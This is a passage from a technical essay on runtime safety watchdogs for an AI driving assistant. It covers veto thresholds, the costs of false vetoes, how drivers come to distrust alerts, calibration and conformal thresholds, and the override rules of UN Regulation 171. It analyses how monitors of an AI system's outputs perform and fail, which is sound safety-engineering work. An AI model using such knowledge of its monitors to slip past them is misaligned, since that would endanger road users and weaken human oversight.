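Without a limit, the watchdog would switch from passing to withholding at p = 20/1000 = 2%. A limit helps most at that point, where it costs 6 units instead of 20. If it cost more than 20 there, it would never be the cheapest response. With F for the fixed cost of the limit, R for the harm it leaves, W for the cost of withholding and C for the harm from passing unsafe advice, it earns its place only if

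F/W + R/C < 1

In the example, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If a limit left 95% of the harm, the sum would be 1.05, and the manufacturer should drop that limit. Stopping a lane change halfway may well leave that much harm.

A further step can meet this condition and still not be worth adding. Suppose a downgrade has an expected loss of 6 + 150p. It would have the lowest expected loss of any response when p is between 8% and 9.3%, but never by more than half a unit. No watchdog can estimate p that precisely, and the driver would have one more kind of response to understand.

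### Why most vetoes are false

Suppose one in 1,000 outputs is unsafe, and the watchdog flags 95% of the unsafe outputs and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 flags, or about 4.5%, are correct.

Catching more unsafe outputs would hardly change this. Even if the watchdog caught every one, only 4.8% of its flags would be correct. To make half the flags correct, engineers would have to cut the false-veto rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

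Under the costs above, the 4.5% falls in the range where the watchdog should limit a flagged output, so withholding every flagged output would be too strict. The table gives the total cost for 100,000 outputs.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No watchdog | 100,000 |
| Withhold every flagged output | 46,860 |
| Limit every flagged output | 28,186 |

A watchdog can thus be worthwhile even if more than 95% of its vetoes are false. Withholding advice would stop being worthwhile at a false-veto rate of about 4.7%. Limiting it, which does much less harm per mistake, would remain worthwhile up to about 38%.

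In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated a similar break-even rate for simulated robot arms, using a monitor that stops an attempt that seems to be failing and starts again. Even if the monitor caught every failure, it would be worse than no monitor if it also interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The real monitors did well on standard measures of accuracy and timing, but acting on their alarms was not better than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons. Every failure in these tests was a timeout, so stopping early could save only time. A car's watchdog can also prevent injuries, which raises its break-even rate, but unsafe advice may be much rarer than a failed grasp, which would lower it.

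### What false alarms do to drivers

These calculations assume that drivers behave the same however often the watchdog is wrong, but research on false warnings suggests that they don't. That research applies most directly to downgrades, which show the driver a message. If the watchdog silently withholds a proposal the driver never asked for, the driver sees no false message to distrust.

Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, put 110 drivers in a simulator and alerted most of them that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. In the third encounter, drivers who had received only true alerts took 14.2 seconds to move over after the vehicle came into view, compared with 18.3 seconds for those who had received at least one false alert. A single false alert had made no significant difference in the second encounter.

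The timing of the false alert matters too. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts and Their Impact* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 80 drivers each received two true alerts and one false one. At their first true alert, drivers held up the emergency vehicle by 1.58 seconds if it was their first alert of any kind, and by 8.45 seconds if they had already had the false one. By the final alert, when everyone had experienced one true and one false alert, the order no longer made a difference. A false veto in an owner's first week with a car may therefore do more damage than one a year later, though the experiment lasted only half an hour.

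False alarms can make a warning useless. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed people short dashcam videos and measured how quickly they spotted hazards. When every beep meant a real hazard, the beeps helped people spot hazards faster, even though one hazard in five had no beep. In a second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard and some beeps were false. The beeps then gave no measurable benefit, even in a group that heard correct beeps 80% of the time.

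In the watchdog example, only 4.5% of the flags are correct. But Song and Wolfe's participants pressed keys in a laboratory and spotted most hazards anyway, which left little room for improvement. They also heard at least 20 false beeps per session, while some simulator studies that found little harm had eight or fewer.

A false message can also change how someone drives. In the simulator study *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two-thirds of drivers took their foot off the accelerator after a false warning, and 6.2% braked. In the running example, slowing down would bring the rear car closer sooner.

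Drivers can also switch the system off. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025, and 54% said they turned off at least one of five assistance features at least some of the time. Half of those who turned off lane keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Most who turned off speed assistance said they didn't need it, so false alarms explain only part of the result.

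The way a manufacturer counts errors can hide how often they occur at the moments that matter to the driver. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research organisation, of systems that display the speed limit. The worst of three cars displayed the right limit for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed, which is when a driver is most likely to look. A false-veto rate for a whole journey could mislead in the same way if most false vetoes occur when the driver wants to overtake.

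### When safe advice is not worth giving

A driver may be better off without some advice, even if it is safe. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) studied AI systems that advise experts such as radiologists. Advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts what the person would have done, and resolving the contradiction takes time and effort. People also reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. The system therefore estimates how likely the person is to be right already and how likely they are to accept the advice, and withholds the advice when the expected benefit is too small.

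The same reasoning can be added to the loss calculation. Suppose the driver accepts only one lane-change proposal in ten, and a rejected proposal does no harm apart from a distraction, counted as a loss of 3 units. The expected loss is then 3 + 100p from passing a proposal and 2 from withholding it, so withholding is better even if the advice is certainly safe. Without the distraction, the driver's reluctance would not affect the choice, because it reduces the harm and the benefit by the same proportion.

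Wolczynski and colleagues found that selective advice added more value than advice on every case, but they relied partly on simulated human behaviour and did not study driving. Their system also learns to give advice that a particular person will find convincing, which would be risky in a car because unsafe advice does more harm when it is persuasive. It seems better to let the assistant decide which safe advice is worth giving and to keep that decision separate from the watchdog's safety thresholds.

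### Repeating a check before acting on it

A watchdog can reduce false vetoes by waiting for several alarms in a row before it acts. If it checks ten times a second, three checks take 0.2 seconds from first to last. With a 2% false-veto rate per check and independent errors, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.02³, or 0.0008%.

False alarms on successive checks are seldom independent, because a cause such as dirt on a lens is still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm had an 80% chance of being followed by another, requiring three in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate only from 2% to 1.3%. The requirement also makes the watchdog miss more real dangers. A watchdog that catches 95% of unsafe outputs on each check would catch only 86% on three checks in a row, assuming the checks are independent.

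Driving data suggest that letting a monitor observe for longer reduces false alarms only slightly. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that reads an object detector's internal activity and is designed to recognise when the detector has missed an object. They set one version to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object. It raised a false alarm on 82.6% of the other frames when given a single frame, and on 77.4% when given eight frames covering 3.5 seconds.

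Before the assistant speaks, the watchdog can hold a proposal back for 0.2 seconds without the driver noticing. But during a lane change, a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m in that time, so one clear alarm should be enough for the watchdog to act.

If any single alarm triggers a veto, however, each extra check raises the chance of a false veto. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts when drivers will take over from the automation. With a target of 5% false alarms per short interval, the model raised a false alarm in 10% of the longer windows made up of those intervals and detected 57% of takeovers. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 2.3% of windows but detected only 33% of takeovers. Neither false-alarm figure is a rate per hour of driving, which is what a driver would notice.

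*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a way to control the false-alarm rate over a whole episode. The monitor accumulates evidence against a barrier certificate, a learned function meant to show that a system will stay safe. It raises an alarm only when the evidence passes a threshold based on the false-alarm probability the engineers will accept. If they choose 5%, a valid certificate has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm during the episode, however often the monitor checks. This guarantee does not cover how many invalid certificates the monitor will catch.

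### Measured trade-offs

A monitor's performance depends heavily on what it checks. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, combined two simple checks. One compared each object's reported position with lidar measurements, and the other tested whether the object's movement was physically plausible. In simulation, the lidar check raised no false alarms until the noise in the positions exceeded about 0.3 m, and the plausibility check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. With a fine grid, the lidar check detected more than 90% of position errors of at least 0.4 m. On real lidar recordings, its detection rate levelled off at about 90% because some objects were hidden from the sensor.

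The monitor was much weaker on speed. It reliably caught sudden speed errors above 2 m/s but caught permanent ones only above 6 m/s. It would therefore probably miss the faulty speed sensor in the running example, whose constant 5 m/s error is enough to hide a failed UN test.

Yatbaz and colleagues' newer monitor had a harder task. It had to recognise an object detector's natural mistakes without a second sensor, whereas Buerkle and colleagues inserted errors of a known size. About 15% of the test frames contained a missed object. The table gives the results for the best version of the monitor.

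| Share of frames with a missed object that the monitor caught | False alarms on the other frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

If a watchdog for driving advice had the same trade-off, and one output in 1,000 were unsafe, it would do more harm than good at every one of these settings, even if it used only limits, the milder response. At 50% detection, for example, a limit does more good than harm only if the false-veto rate is below 20%. Yatbaz and colleagues intend their monitor as one lightweight signal among others, and a driving-advice watchdog with this trade-off could serve as no more than that.

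How far ahead a monitor looks can also affect its errors in unexpected ways. In the fault-free test in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% of commands when looking one step ahead, 8% at four steps and 11% at six, but only 2% at eight. The eight-step version was also the only one to complete every mission. The paper still recommends four steps, after also considering faults and computing time. The mission success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting, so the dip at eight steps may be chance.

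### Calibrating the probability

The cost calculation works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the advice with an estimated risk of 5% is unsafe. *ProbGuard* (2025) shows how poor calibration can lead to false alarms. Its monitor intervenes when its estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In driving tests where nothing unsafe happened, it raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30%, but it flagged three-quarters of the cases at 50% and all of them at 70%.

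Under the example costs, the watchdog should withhold advice when the probability that it is safe is below 91%. With *ProbGuard*'s estimates, that rule would block everything. A 30% threshold worked in the tests, but if the estimates were true probabilities, it would allow advice with up to a 70% chance of a violation. An engineer can tune a threshold on these estimates by trial and error but can't use them as probabilities.

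Asking a language model the same question several times gives another estimate of risk, but a coarse one. With ten answers, the smallest estimate above zero is 10%, which already exceeds the 9% threshold for withholding. The watchdog would pass advice if all ten answers agreed, withhold it if even one differed, and never use a limit.

Derner found a related problem in two of six model configurations, where a version that relied on the vote alone never executed a clear instruction because even a unanimous vote did not produce enough confidence. Derner's solution combines the vote with the model's graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk, using a formula fitted to examples with known answers. It needs 11 model responses per decision, which may take too long in a car, although another version needs only two.

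Very low thresholds require a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.25% of the advice in a category is unsafe, engineers need about 1,200 examples, all of them safe. They would need more for each combination of road and weather in which the estimate might differ.

Conformal prediction sets a threshold directly from examples, without estimating p. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a driver warning system. In its simplest form, engineers collect n situations known to be unsafe, record the danger score the monitor gives each one, and set the alarm threshold at the lowest score. If the next unsafe situation comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it scores lowest, and so escapes the alarm, is at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 examples,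 the monitor misses no more than 1% of unsafe situations on average.

If only one output in 1,000 is unsafe, collecting 99 unsafe examples takes about 99,000 outputs. Luo and colleagues used a simulator to help tune the system, so the guarantee depends on how closely the simulated dangers resemble real ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, although they observed few. A monitor with a poor danger score would meet the guarantee by flagging nearly everything.

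*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes both a conformal threshold and one that balances missed events against false alarms on past data. It recommends the conformal threshold where misses are more serious. Derner objects that a conformal guarantee doesn't account for the consequences of the resulting actions and fails when conditions change, but acknowledges that calibrated probabilities also get worse when conditions change. A manufacturer could use a conformal threshold to cap the share of missed vetoes, compare consequences to choose between a limit and a block, and recheck the threshold and the comparison after every update to the assistant.

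### Fixed or adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold is easier to verify. IIHS's draft *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026) tests on a closed track whether a car warns a driver who exceeds the speed limit. A tester can repeat such a test and expect the same result. Drivers can also learn what to expect.

The harm from a wrong decision changes with the situation, however. A car at 15 m/s has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 30 m/s. If the harm from unsafe advice also fell to a quarter, the watchdog in the example could pass advice with a risk of up to 1% and limit advice with a risk between 1% and 36%. The thresholds for 30 m/s would then be needlessly strict in slow traffic. *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (2015) examines in general how three-way thresholds change when losses vary over time.

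Rain makes a dangerous lane change more likely, which engineers can account for by raising the probability p. It may also make a crash worse, which they can account for by lowering the thresholds to reflect the greater harm. But if they also lower the thresholds because danger is more likely, they count that effect twice.

The driver's state affects the middle steps most. Suppose downgrading advice to a message has an expected loss of 2 + 200p because an attentive driver notices four out of five dangers. If a distracted driver notices only one in 20, the expected loss rises to 2 + 950p. The sum in the earlier condition is then 1.05, so the downgrade is no longer worth using. The watchdog should pass the advice when p is below 2% and withhold it when p is above 2%.

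To use this rule, the car has to decide when a driver counts as distracted. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest 50% as a natural threshold, since above it the driver is more likely to be in a good state than a bad one, but they allow for a stricter value. A 50% threshold is right only if relying on a distracted driver is as bad as wrongly doubting an attentive one. Relying on a distracted driver is usually worse, so the car should require more than 50% confidence that the driver is attentive.

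Adjusting the thresholds for more conditions requires more testing. Three speed ranges, three kinds of weather and two driver states give 18 sets of thresholds, and if any of these conditions is measured wrongly, the monitor applies the wrong set. Simulation may not show which set is safest, because tests can end without any collisions, as Qiu and Schotten's did.

A reasonable compromise is a small number of tested sets of thresholds, perhaps one for town driving and one for motorways, with a stricter set for bad weather. Switching between them needs hysteresis, as in the four-state design. If the monitor can't tell which set applies, it should use the strictest.

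### Limits that no cost calculation may move

An expected-cost calculation can justify passing almost any command if p is low enough. Suppose the watchdog in the Z20 had estimated a 0.1% risk that the lighting command was wrong. Using the example costs, it would have passed the command, and the headlights would have gone out. The calculation cannot reveal that such an estimate is badly wrong.

Derner's method executed none of 142 unsafe instructions in testing, but its true failure rate could still be about 2%. For an action that can kill someone, a rule that ignores p is safer. The monitor should block a command to switch off the headlights of a moving car in the dark, however confident the assistant is and however much the driver would benefit.

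The threshold calculation also weighs the driver's delay against harm that may fall on someone in another car, who gains nothing from the manoeuvre. A manufacturer whose customers complain about false vetoes will be tempted to raise the thresholds, and a hard limit caps how far it can raise them.

Hard limits cause false vetoes of their own, so they should be few and rest on quantities the car can measure. Some cause almost no false vetoes. In the tests Awan reports, all three cars displayed speed limits that don't exist in the United Kingdom, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out such readings. The filter can't reject a correct reading as long as its list of legal limits is complete.

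The choice of limit matters more for lane changes. The UN distance is a better hard limit than the RSS distance, which would block too many ordinary manoeuvres. If a gap exceeds the UN distance but fails the RSS test, the watchdog can raise p and then weigh the costs. In the running example, the 60 m gap exceeds the hard limit when the rear car is travelling at 35 m/s. At 40 m/s, the gap is just short of the UN distance with the longer delay, so the watchdog has to withhold the proposal even if its estimate of p is close to zero.

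## What the driver may overrule

A hard limit stops the software from changing lanes into a gap that is too short, but the driver can still steer left by hand. Driver override covers four separate powers: refusing the assistant's advice, cancelling a manoeuvre under way, overruling the watchdog's veto, and switching the watchdog off.

### Four powers

The power to refuse advice is the easiest to justify. The driver may know something the car does not, such as a plan to leave at the next exit, and refusing a lane change normally leaves the car where it was. But drivers also refuse good advice, which matters little when the advice is to overtake a lorry but can be dangerous when it is to slow down for ice. If the car's present course is dangerous, its safety should not depend on whether the driver accepts a suggestion.

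If the watchdog fails to veto a dangerous manoeuvre, the driver's power to cancel it midway is the last protection. But cancelling can be more dangerous than finishing, for example when a driver panics halfway into the left lane and brakes in front of a faster car. Engineers can't prevent this without disabling the brake pedal. They can, however, decide how the car responds to a milder signal, such as the driver cancelling the indicator or saying "stop". The car could then follow the stored path back to its original lane instead of braking.

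Overruling a veto is possible only if the driver knows about it, so it applies mainly to manoeuvres that the driver requested. The case for it rests on how often vetoes are false. In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, the watchdog flagged 2,093, of which only 95 were unsafe. Suppose drivers learn of every flag and overrule 90% of the false vetoes. The total cost then depends on how many of the correct vetoes they overrule as well:

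| Correct vetoes that drivers overrule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Drivers have no override | 46,860 |
| 10% | 20,206 |
| 20% | 29,516 |
| 50% | 57,446 |
| 90% | 94,686 |

On these invented figures, the override is worth having as long as drivers overrule fewer than about 39% of the correct vetoes. A driver who looks in the mirror before overruling may stay below that rate. The last row describes a driver who has learned that nearly every veto is false and overrules them out of habit, which is almost as bad as having no watchdog.

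One argument for letting the driver switch the watchdog off is that a faulty sensor can make it block everything. But switching it off also removes protection from future errors, and people in other cars share that risk without having a say. One solution is to cut the assistant's access to the controls whenever the watchdog is off, so that the driver can still drive but an unchecked assistant can't control the car. Similarly, UN Regulation 171 allows a Level 2 system to become active only if the car's other required safety systems, such as emergency braking, are working.

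No regulation ranks the driver, the assistant and the watchdog for every kind of disagreement. The following order would fit these arguments:

| Disagreement | Who prevails | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The driver refuses a proposal that the watchdog passed | Driver | The car keeps its lane |
| The watchdog withholds a proposal that the driver did not ask for | Watchdog | The driver hears nothing but can still change lanes by hand |
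| The driver requests a lane change, and the watchdog estimates that the risk is too high | Driver, after a second confirmation | The override covers this one manoeuvre and then expires |
| The driver requests a lane change that breaks a hard limit | Watchdog | The software refuses and gives the reason |
| The driver steers against a manoeuvre under way | Driver | The manoeuvre ends |
| The driver switches the watchdog off | Driver | The assistant loses its access to the controls |
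| A collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted | Emergency braking | The car brakes |

### What Regulation 171 lets the driver override

In the UNECE text, driver override means any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes in the assistance through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering. The driver must be able to override the system safely or switch it off at any time. The system starts each journey switched off, and only a deliberate action by the driver may switch it on.

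Each control has its own rule:

| What the driver does | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Give up control of the speed |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Give way, then resume at no more than the current maximum speed |
| Steers | Give up steering assistance, though it may tolerate small corrections, for example around a pothole |

The steering effort needed for an override may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the force it takes to hold up a 5 kg weight. Under the amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), steering during a manoeuvre also ends it, unless the driver is steering the same way or making a minor correction.

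The amendments weakened the override by braking. Originally, the system could not resume control of the speed until the driver took a separate action. It may now resume by itself if the driver's braking reduced the speed by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds, an average of about 4.2 m/s², which is firm braking. If a driver brakes within that limit for debris that the sensors missed, then releases the pedal, the system may speed up again towards the debris, although it must do so gradually and in a way the driver can control.

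None of these rules lets the driver force the software to act. The system may begin a manoeuvre the driver commands only when it is safe, and not if it detects a collision risk in the planned path. If the driver tries to switch on a feature that is unavailable because of a fault, the system must report the fault. The driver may always drive by hand but may not order the system to do something it classifies as dangerous. A watchdog with hard limits is well suited to this division between manual driving and commands to the system.

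The driver can exceed the speed limit by pressing the accelerator, but the system may not let the driver set a standing margin above it. When the limit drops below the current maximum speed, the system normally adopts the lower limit automatically, though manufacturers may let the driver confirm or reject the change first.

### Three ways to start a manoeuvre

Regulation 171 distinguishes manoeuvres by who decides to begin them. The difference matters most when the driver does nothing.

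| Type | How it begins | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it, without a prior request from the system | Nothing happens |
| Driver-confirmed | The system proposes it and the driver agrees | The system may not begin |
| System-initiated | The system announces it and leaves time to refuse | The system goes ahead |

The type of manoeuvre also affects whether the system is designed to follow traffic law. According to UNECE's introduction to the regulation, when the driver initiates a manoeuvre, the system only assists and does not ensure that it is legal. When the system initiates one, its designers have to aim for compliance with national traffic rules. The driver remains responsible in both cases.

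The original regulation named system-initiated manoeuvres but left the section for their rules blank, and the first amendments filled it in. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the system may initiate a manoeuvre only on a motorway, including its slip roads, and only while it still requires the driver's hands on the wheel. There must be a good reason for the manoeuvre, such as following the route. The system must give the driver an easily accessible way to refuse, and it may not begin the manoeuvre within seven seconds of a request to look at the road. It must also first detect that the driver has looked where the manoeuvre requires, which applies to driver-confirmed manoeuvres too.

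The driver must confirm at least once a month, while the car is stationary, that they have read and understood the instructions. The interval can be extended to three months if the car can tell its users apart.

After a refusal, the system may not begin the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. But circumstances on a motorway change every few seconds, so a watchdog could make the rule stricter by defining what counts as a change. In the running example, that might include a new slow vehicle ahead but not a slightly larger gap in the left lane.

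### What the UN bodies approved in 2026

In January 2026, a UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) approved a second series of amendments as a draft. *Briefing* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), describes two main changes. A system could initiate manoeuvres on motorways and similar roads while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and on urban and rural roads provided the driver's hands stay on it. The summary at GlobalAutoRegs adds that the proposal strengthens driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events.

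The January decision left the law unchanged and sent the draft to the next level, where the countries that apply UN vehicle regulations adopted it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Commission (2025) explains that after adoption, UNECE notifies the countries, and the text takes effect unless enough of them object within six months.

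UNECE notified the countries of the first amendments on 26 March 2025, and the text became binding on 26 September (United Nations, 2025). On the same timetable, the second series would take effect around the end of 2026 at the earliest, so the stricter motorway rules of the first series should still apply in early December 2026.

Regulators are maintaining several versions of the rules at once, which makes it easy to misread what a car may do. A supplement listed at GlobalAutoRegs deletes references to system-initiated manoeuvres to avoid misinterpretation. The deletions apparently apply to the original version, which never contained rules for such manoeuvres. All 41 countries that voted supported the supplement.

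Another proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), concerns the first series and describes hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. When experts discussed the idea in May, China found it incompatible with its road classes, France said it was intended only for the second series, and Norway asked about its safety benefits. The working party amended the proposal and sent it on for a vote in November 2026.

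### The objections and the replies

ETSC opposes the expansion mainly because drivers do less of the driving but keep the same legal duties. Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, objects in its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that "the human remains 100% legally responsible for every action the vehicle takes". ETSC also doubts that drivers could override the car in time at roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings, unless they already had a foot on the brake.

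Mütze (2024) set out the argument in more detail in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*. Supporters of Level 2 systems find it acceptable that the systems miss some hazards, since a human is supervising. But people are poor at supervising automation for long periods, so regulators require a camera to watch the driver. The camera can check where the driver is looking but not whether the driver is thinking about the road. Mütze asks why regulators keep adding safeguards to Level 2 systems when Level 3 systems, which take responsibility for the driving while active, are already on sale. He does not object to emergency functions, such as steering to the hard shoulder when a driver becomes unresponsive.

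Some governments also had doubts. The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) show that China's representative asked in January whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative raised a similar question and worried that the new permissions would bring assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series adds uses and is not meant to correct safety defects in the previous one.

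That does not answer China's question, because a series can add uses for good reasons without anyone knowing how safe the previous uses were in practice. The working party's chair came closer to an answer, saying that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that data from any delegation would be welcome.

Manufacturers stress that the driver stays in control. BMW's Mihiar Ayoubi, quoted in Robotics & Automation News (2025), said: "The driver remains involved, our systems are controllable at all times". BMW's Motorway Assistant allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes once the driver confirms. The suppliers' association CLEPA, which contributed to the original regulation, welcomed it and emphasised that the driver remains fully responsible. ETSC's objection, however, concerns the driver who has to use the controls, rather than whether the controls allow an override.

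UNECE warns in the regulation's introduction that the better a system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. It also acknowledges that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The regulators and ETSC therefore largely agree about the risk, but they disagree about whether warnings and monitoring reduce it enough.

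### Whether the driver can refuse in time

Under the original regulation, the driver should get at least three seconds' notice of a system-initiated manoeuvre, where possible. At 30 m/s, the car covers 90 m in that time. If the driver needs one second to notice the message, one to check the mirror and half a second to respond, half a second is left.

The mirror check is also harder than it sounds. When the rear car is 60 m away, its image in the mirror grows by about an eleventh in the first second if it is closing at 5 m/s, and by a fifth if it is closing at 10 m/s. A driver has to recognise that difference in a short glance to catch the faulty speed reading in the running example.

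A driver who is looking elsewhere has even less time. The table shows the original regulation's deadlines for the car to respond to a driver who keeps looking away.

| Time since the driver looked away | Required response | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | A request to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 s | A more intense request, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 s | An instruction to take control | 390 m |
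| 18 s | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 540 m |

A driver may glance away for five seconds, but the car need only give three seconds' notice, so under these two rules alone a driver could miss the whole announcement. A manufacturer can make the car warn earlier. The gaze condition in the first amendments also largely addresses this problem, because the car may not begin the announced action unless the driver has looked in the right direction. Mütze considers even five seconds 2.5 times too long.

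Drivers who are watching the road may still not be ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 106 people drive a highly reliable assisted car on a test track. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, although the researchers had explicitly told some of them about the system's limits. The drivers seem to have expected the car to deal with it.

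This result is more worrying for a driver's veto than slow reactions are, because a longer notice period helps a driver who reacts slowly but not one who sees the danger and assumes the car has detected it too.

Drivers who have handed over more of the task also vary widely in how long they take to resume it. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 113 km/h when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. That range makes an average a poor basis for a deadline, although the times do not show how fast the drivers could have reacted in an emergency. The amended Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers to assume that a hands-off driver will respond to an instruction to take the wheel in under one second, unless they can show that the car stays controllable.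 That minimum would be an optimistic estimate of a driver's actual response time.

Drivers also seem to pay less attention the more they use assisted driving. Mütze cites work by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers with experience of assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted when the system was on as when they drove manually. Reagan and colleagues found that the longer people used such systems, the more often they took both hands off the wheel or handled a phone. These findings do not show how many of the distracted drivers would have missed a warning.

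The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed a 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, partly to the driver relying too much on Autopilot and probably being distracted by a phone game. It also named overreliance as a cause of a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, where a lorry had failed to give way. These cases show that overreliance can contribute to fatal crashes, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because investigators choose serious crashes.

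Mütze also discusses a study that found no dangerous overtrust among Autopilot users, which it attributed to the system making mistakes often enough to keep them alert. If that is right, improving the assistant could make the driver's veto less reliable, and so could a watchdog that removes the assistant's visible errors, because the driver would see fewer reasons to check. Engineers should therefore not treat the driver as an independent third check of constant quality.

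IIHS rates how well cars guard against such inattention. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it rated one of 14 partial-automation systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Cars score better if they monitor both gaze and hands, escalate their warnings quickly and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive if the driver does not respond. The criteria also require the driver to initiate or confirm every automated lane change, so a system-initiated lane change that complies with Regulation 171 would fail that criterion.

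### Silence or confirmation

Driver-confirmed manoeuvres need explicit confirmation, while system-initiated ones go ahead on silent consent. To compare them, consider an unsafe proposal that the watchdog has missed. Let q be the probability that the driver does not respond in time, and m the probability that a driver who does respond overlooks the danger. The manoeuvre then goes ahead with probability:

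silent consent = q + (1 − q)m

explicit confirmation = (1 − q)m

If q and m are both 20%, silent consent lets through 36% of these manoeuvres and explicit confirmation lets through 16%. The difference is always q, because an inattentive driver's silence counts as approval under silent consent and as refusal under explicit confirmation.

When the driver does not respond, explicit confirmation also blocks safe manoeuvres, which are far more common than unsafe ones. In the earlier example, the watchdog passes 97,907 of the 100,000 outputs, and five of these are unsafe. If the driver does not respond, carrying out all the passed outputs leads to an average loss of about 0.05 units per output, compared with 20 units for withholding them. Unsafe outputs would have to be nearly 400 times as harmful before explicit confirmation led to the smaller loss.

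Judged only on expected loss, silent consent is the better rule when the watchdog is good, but this assumes that the watchdog performs as well as it did in tests and that the driver is equally attentive under both rules. A driver who never has to answer may stop listening, which raises q just when the watchdog's sensor might be failing.

Drivers can also confirm out of habit. If half of the drivers who respond press the button without looking, explicit confirmation lets through 48% of the unsafe manoeuvres, more than silent consent does with drivers who look. Safety depends on whether the driver checks the road, so the gaze condition in Regulation 171 may help more than the button. Explicit confirmation is still the better default for an assistant whose advice has no long record, because the car stays in its lane if the driver misses the message.

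### When the car overrules the driver

Software can advise the driver, share the controls like a co-pilot, or act as a guardian that overrides the driver. Overriding the driver is easiest to justify when no time is left. Under Regulation 171, a collision is imminent when avoiding it would take braking of at least 5 m/s². A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s reaches that point 90 m away. A driver who starts braking 1.5 seconds later has 45 m left and would need 10 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² assumed earlier for an emergency stop.

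An active Level 2 system must not suppress emergency braking. If emergency braking stops the car, the system must not drive off again without the driver's input. Under UN Regulation 152, however, the driver can interrupt emergency braking with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator hard. This makes sense when the car brakes for something that isn't there and a lorry is close behind, but it also lets a driver who presses the wrong pedal in panic cancel the braking.

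Under Regulation 171, if a driver's inattention makes the car start a safe stop more than once, manufacturers must also stop the driver from reactivating the system for the rest of the journey, though the driver may continue without it.

Sharing control is harder than advising or intervening. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the software plans to pass on the right, averaging the two paths would steer the car into it. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), a research system for shared driving, combines the two plans at the level of strategy. A vision-language model infers the driver's intention from the driver's actions and the scene, then looks for a strategy that fits both that intention and the automated planner's. In the running example, it might infer that the driver wants to overtake, and choose to do so after the fast car has passed.

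This keeps the driver and the car from steering against each other, but it leaves a language model to resolve their disagreements. If the model misreads the driver's intention, the car may carry out a coherent plan that nobody wanted. The watchdog would have to check the combined plan like any other output, and the driver would still need a direct way to cancel it.

### What a safety guarantee is worth if the driver disobeys

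A system that only advises can't guarantee safety by itself, because the driver decides what the car does. Engineers can at most prove a conditional statement:

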